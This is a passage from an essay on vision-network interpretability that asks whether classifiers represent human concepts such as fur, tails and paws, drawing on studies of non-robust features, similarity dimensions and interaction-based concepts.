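Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so even many bottles side by side count as a texture. Fur fits this definition well. A network might represent fur as a pattern of fine, roughly parallel lines, wherever they appear, whereas people understand it as an animal's body covering. It follows the animal's outline, and people still recognize it as fur in a photograph too blurred to show a single hair.

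In ordinary photographs of cats, a fur pattern and a furry body nearly always appear together, so a probe trained to separate furry cats from hairless ones could succeed by detecting either. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could put the fur pattern only on the cat's body in one set of images and only on the wall behind a hairless cat in another. If the pattern raises the "cat" output equally in both places, the network is detecting the pattern but not whether it covers a body. The label "fur" would then be fair for photographs of cats but misleading for photographs of rugs.

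A network could also detect fur correctly but give it the wrong importance. People call the elephant-skinned animal a cat even though it has no fur. Freiesleben similarly argues that a panda's shape should outweigh its texture, even if the texture looks like a gibbon's to a classifier.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Fur is at least visible. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks also use patterns that people cannot perceive. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With y = 1 for cats and y = −1 for everything else, a feature is useful if

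E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ to the pixels:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a feature averages 0.2 on cats and −0.2 on other things, and an invisible change to the pixels can shift it by 1 in either direction. The feature helps classify ordinary photographs, but someone who alters the pixels can flip its sign. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust.

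To show that these features are useful, the researchers slightly changed the pixels of each training image until a standard network gave it a chosen label. They then relabelled the image to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
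|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because a network that learns from what people can see would have an accuracy close to zero there. If every dog has the label "cat", that network will classify real dogs as cats. The new networks scored far higher, so they must have learned something from the invisible changes that also occurs in real images of each class.

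Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as networks rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This claim is too strong if it includes partial explanations. The experiment shows that invisible patterns are enough for fairly good accuracy when the visible ones mislead, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on either kind. A network could use both tails and invisible patterns, in which case "it uses tails" would be true but incomplete.

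Some of these features may also be closer to human concepts than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people can name, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a more detailed list of concepts would match some of the features that seem to have no human equivalent.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful beyond classification. They built one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, trained networks on each in several ways, and measured how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks trained with labels on the non-robust images reached 64.5% of the accuracy they had with ordinary images. Networks trained without labels, to remove noise from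 images, reached only 14.1%. With the robust images, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one kind of training. That is a good reason not to call them general knowledge about cats, but a "cat" subnetwork comes from a classifier trained with labels, so it can still rely on them.

Not every invisible change that fools a network reveals a hidden feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes changes that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. A bug does not show that the network uses some unnamed pattern to recognise cats.

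### Do people and networks group objects in the same way?

Another approach is to compare how people and networks judge similarity. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that networks represented some human concepts well, including animals and food, and others badly, including royal and sports-related objects. The training data and objective mattered much more than the size of the network. The result for animals suggests that networks may represent "cat" well as a whole, but it doesn't show which properties make two animals similar to a network.

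Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for those properties. They used 4.7 million judgements in which people had seen three objects and picked the odd one out. For VGG-16, they simulated the same task from the activations z in the layer before the output. The similarity of images i and j was

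S = zᵢ · zⱼ

and the odd one out was the image left over from the most similar pair. They then searched for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices, with each object having a value of zero or more on each dimension. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, and people gave them labels such as food, technology, round and green. Heat maps highlighted the expected regions, and synthetic images made to score highly on a dimension fitted its label. When the researchers altered colour, shape or background, the dimensions mostly changed as predicted. By the standards of most interpretability work, this would be strong evidence that the dimensions matched human concepts.

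The direct comparison with people revealed problems that these checks had missed. One network dimension seemed to stand for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Perhaps it responds to a pattern that fur shares with wire, or to things that often appear in photographs of animals. A dimension for string also included objects that were not string-like. Overall, the network's dimensions were more visual, while the human ones were mostly about what kind of thing an object is. In many cases, people and the network chose the same odd one out for different reasons, so matching choices are weak evidence that they use the same features.

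More recent models may be closer to people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues, who gave the odd-one-out task to a language model and to a model that handles text and images. They found 66 dimensions for each, many easy to interpret and strongly aligned with the human ones. But the animal dimension in VGG-16 was also easy to interpret, so each dimension needs to be checked on the objects where people and the model disagree.

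Some dimensions recur across many networks. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner examined more than 200,000 dimensions and found shared ones that capture meaning as well as simple image statistics. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and asked people to label a sample of 1,059. People judged 78% of the dimensions that rarely recurred in other models to be about neither meaning nor visual appearance, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones.

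How widely a dimension was shared had almost no correlation (0.08) with how much it contributed to its own model's pattern of similarities. A researcher who ignored the unlabelled dimensions as noise would often discard ones that matter as much as the nameable ones. The measure concerns similarity between objects, so it doesn't show that the unlabelled dimensions matter for the "cat" output.

### What representing a concept would require

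Whether this counts as having a concept depends on what a concept is. Freiesleben starts from what concepts do instead of defining the word. Someone who has the concept of a tail can tell which things are tails and use the concept in further tasks. On this account, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

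Freiesleben argues that the evidence for single units fails on both counts, because their overlap with human outlines is low and, in one study, removing a unit reduced accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average. Networks also don't need such units. Techniques like dropout make units less selective without harming performance, and in one experiment discouraging selectivity improved performance. So a network's high accuracy in recognizing cats gives little reason to expect that it has a unit for tails.

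Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give another reason to doubt that networks would arrive at human concepts by accident. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and reuse them across many tasks, whereas a classifier only has to produce labels. CLIP is a test of this argument because it learned from captions, which people wrote to communicate. It was the closest to people of the 12 networks in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, and Mahner and colleagues' 2025 study found that it was less biased towards visual properties than other networks, though still biased.

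The two conditions need refining for the cat example. The invented tail-and-rope unit meets the first condition as stated, so we must also require selectivity. A single tail unit can fail the second condition just because it has a backup. Freiesleben's definition allows for this, since a "part" of a model can be a group of units. The argument is therefore much stronger against a single tail unit than against a tail subnetwork.

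### Are stable interactions concepts?

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, defend a more generous view. They look for combinations of input regions that affect the output only when all of them are present. If v(T) is the output when only the regions in T are visible and the rest are masked, the effect of a combination S is

I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

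where |S| is the number of regions in S. Suppose the "cat" output is 0 with everything masked, 1 with only the tail visible, 1 with only the paws, and 5 with both. The interaction between tail and paws is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. The effects of all the combinations always add up to the full output, so the sum alone proves nothing about what the network has learned.

Li and Zhang therefore set four further requirements and tested them on tables, small image tasks and 3D models:

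- **Few combinations should matter.** About 20 to 80 had a noticeable effect on a typical input.
- **The same ones should recur across examples.** A list of 30 to 100 combinations covered more than 60% to 80% of the important ones in a category.
- **Different networks should learn them.** Between 50% and 95% of a network's important combinations were also important in another network, compared with under 5% for random combinations.
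- **Each should push consistently for or against a label.** The average consistency was usually above 0.8, on a scale where the minimum is 0.5.

They also found that wrong labels and noisy inputs made the combinations less stable. When every bird was blue and every background red, the networks relied less on combinations of regions, presumably because colour alone was enough.

This is good evidence that networks learn stable patterns, but the patterns need not be human concepts. If "tail" and "paws" in the example were "sofa" and "cushion", the interaction would still be 3, and it could meet all four requirements. In the 3D models, region names like "front wheel" came from the dataset's annotators. Even with those names, few people would have predicted that the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered the output for motorbikes. Li and Zhang say it is hard to call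 these interactions an essential explanation of a network.

Their method would still be useful for cats. A strong interaction between tail and paws would suggest that the network combines body parts, whereas a network that only added up patches of fur pattern would show little interaction. But the calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so it can't show which subnetwork combines the parts.

### When a search finds nothing

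A network may have a concept of paws even if a search for a paw feature finds none. Annotators matched only 7% of AlexNet's filters to object parts, but the missing parts could be spread over several filters, too small for the scoring method, or too rare in the photographs. Similarly, the method in the 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues cannot recover features in superposition, so some dimensions that people could not label might be mixtures of ones they could label.

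How much a failed search proves depends on how often the method finds a concept that is there. Suppose a classifier is as likely as not to have a paw feature, and the search never reports one by mistake. If the search finds existing paw features only 30% of the time, the probability that the classifier has one after a failed search is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a network relies on paw features, and a search finds none. If the search usually misses such features, the probability barely moves from 50%. If it finds them 95% of the time, the probability falls to about 5%. Researchers could estimate this detection rate by planting paw features, provided they were as small and as widely spread as real ones might be.

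Rendering the same cats with and without paws would test directly whether paws matter to the label. If removing the paws doesn't change the "cat" output, even when the head and tail are hidden, the network probably doesn't use paws to recognise cats. It might still represent paws in an earlier layer, for example because they help distinguish a bear from a dog.
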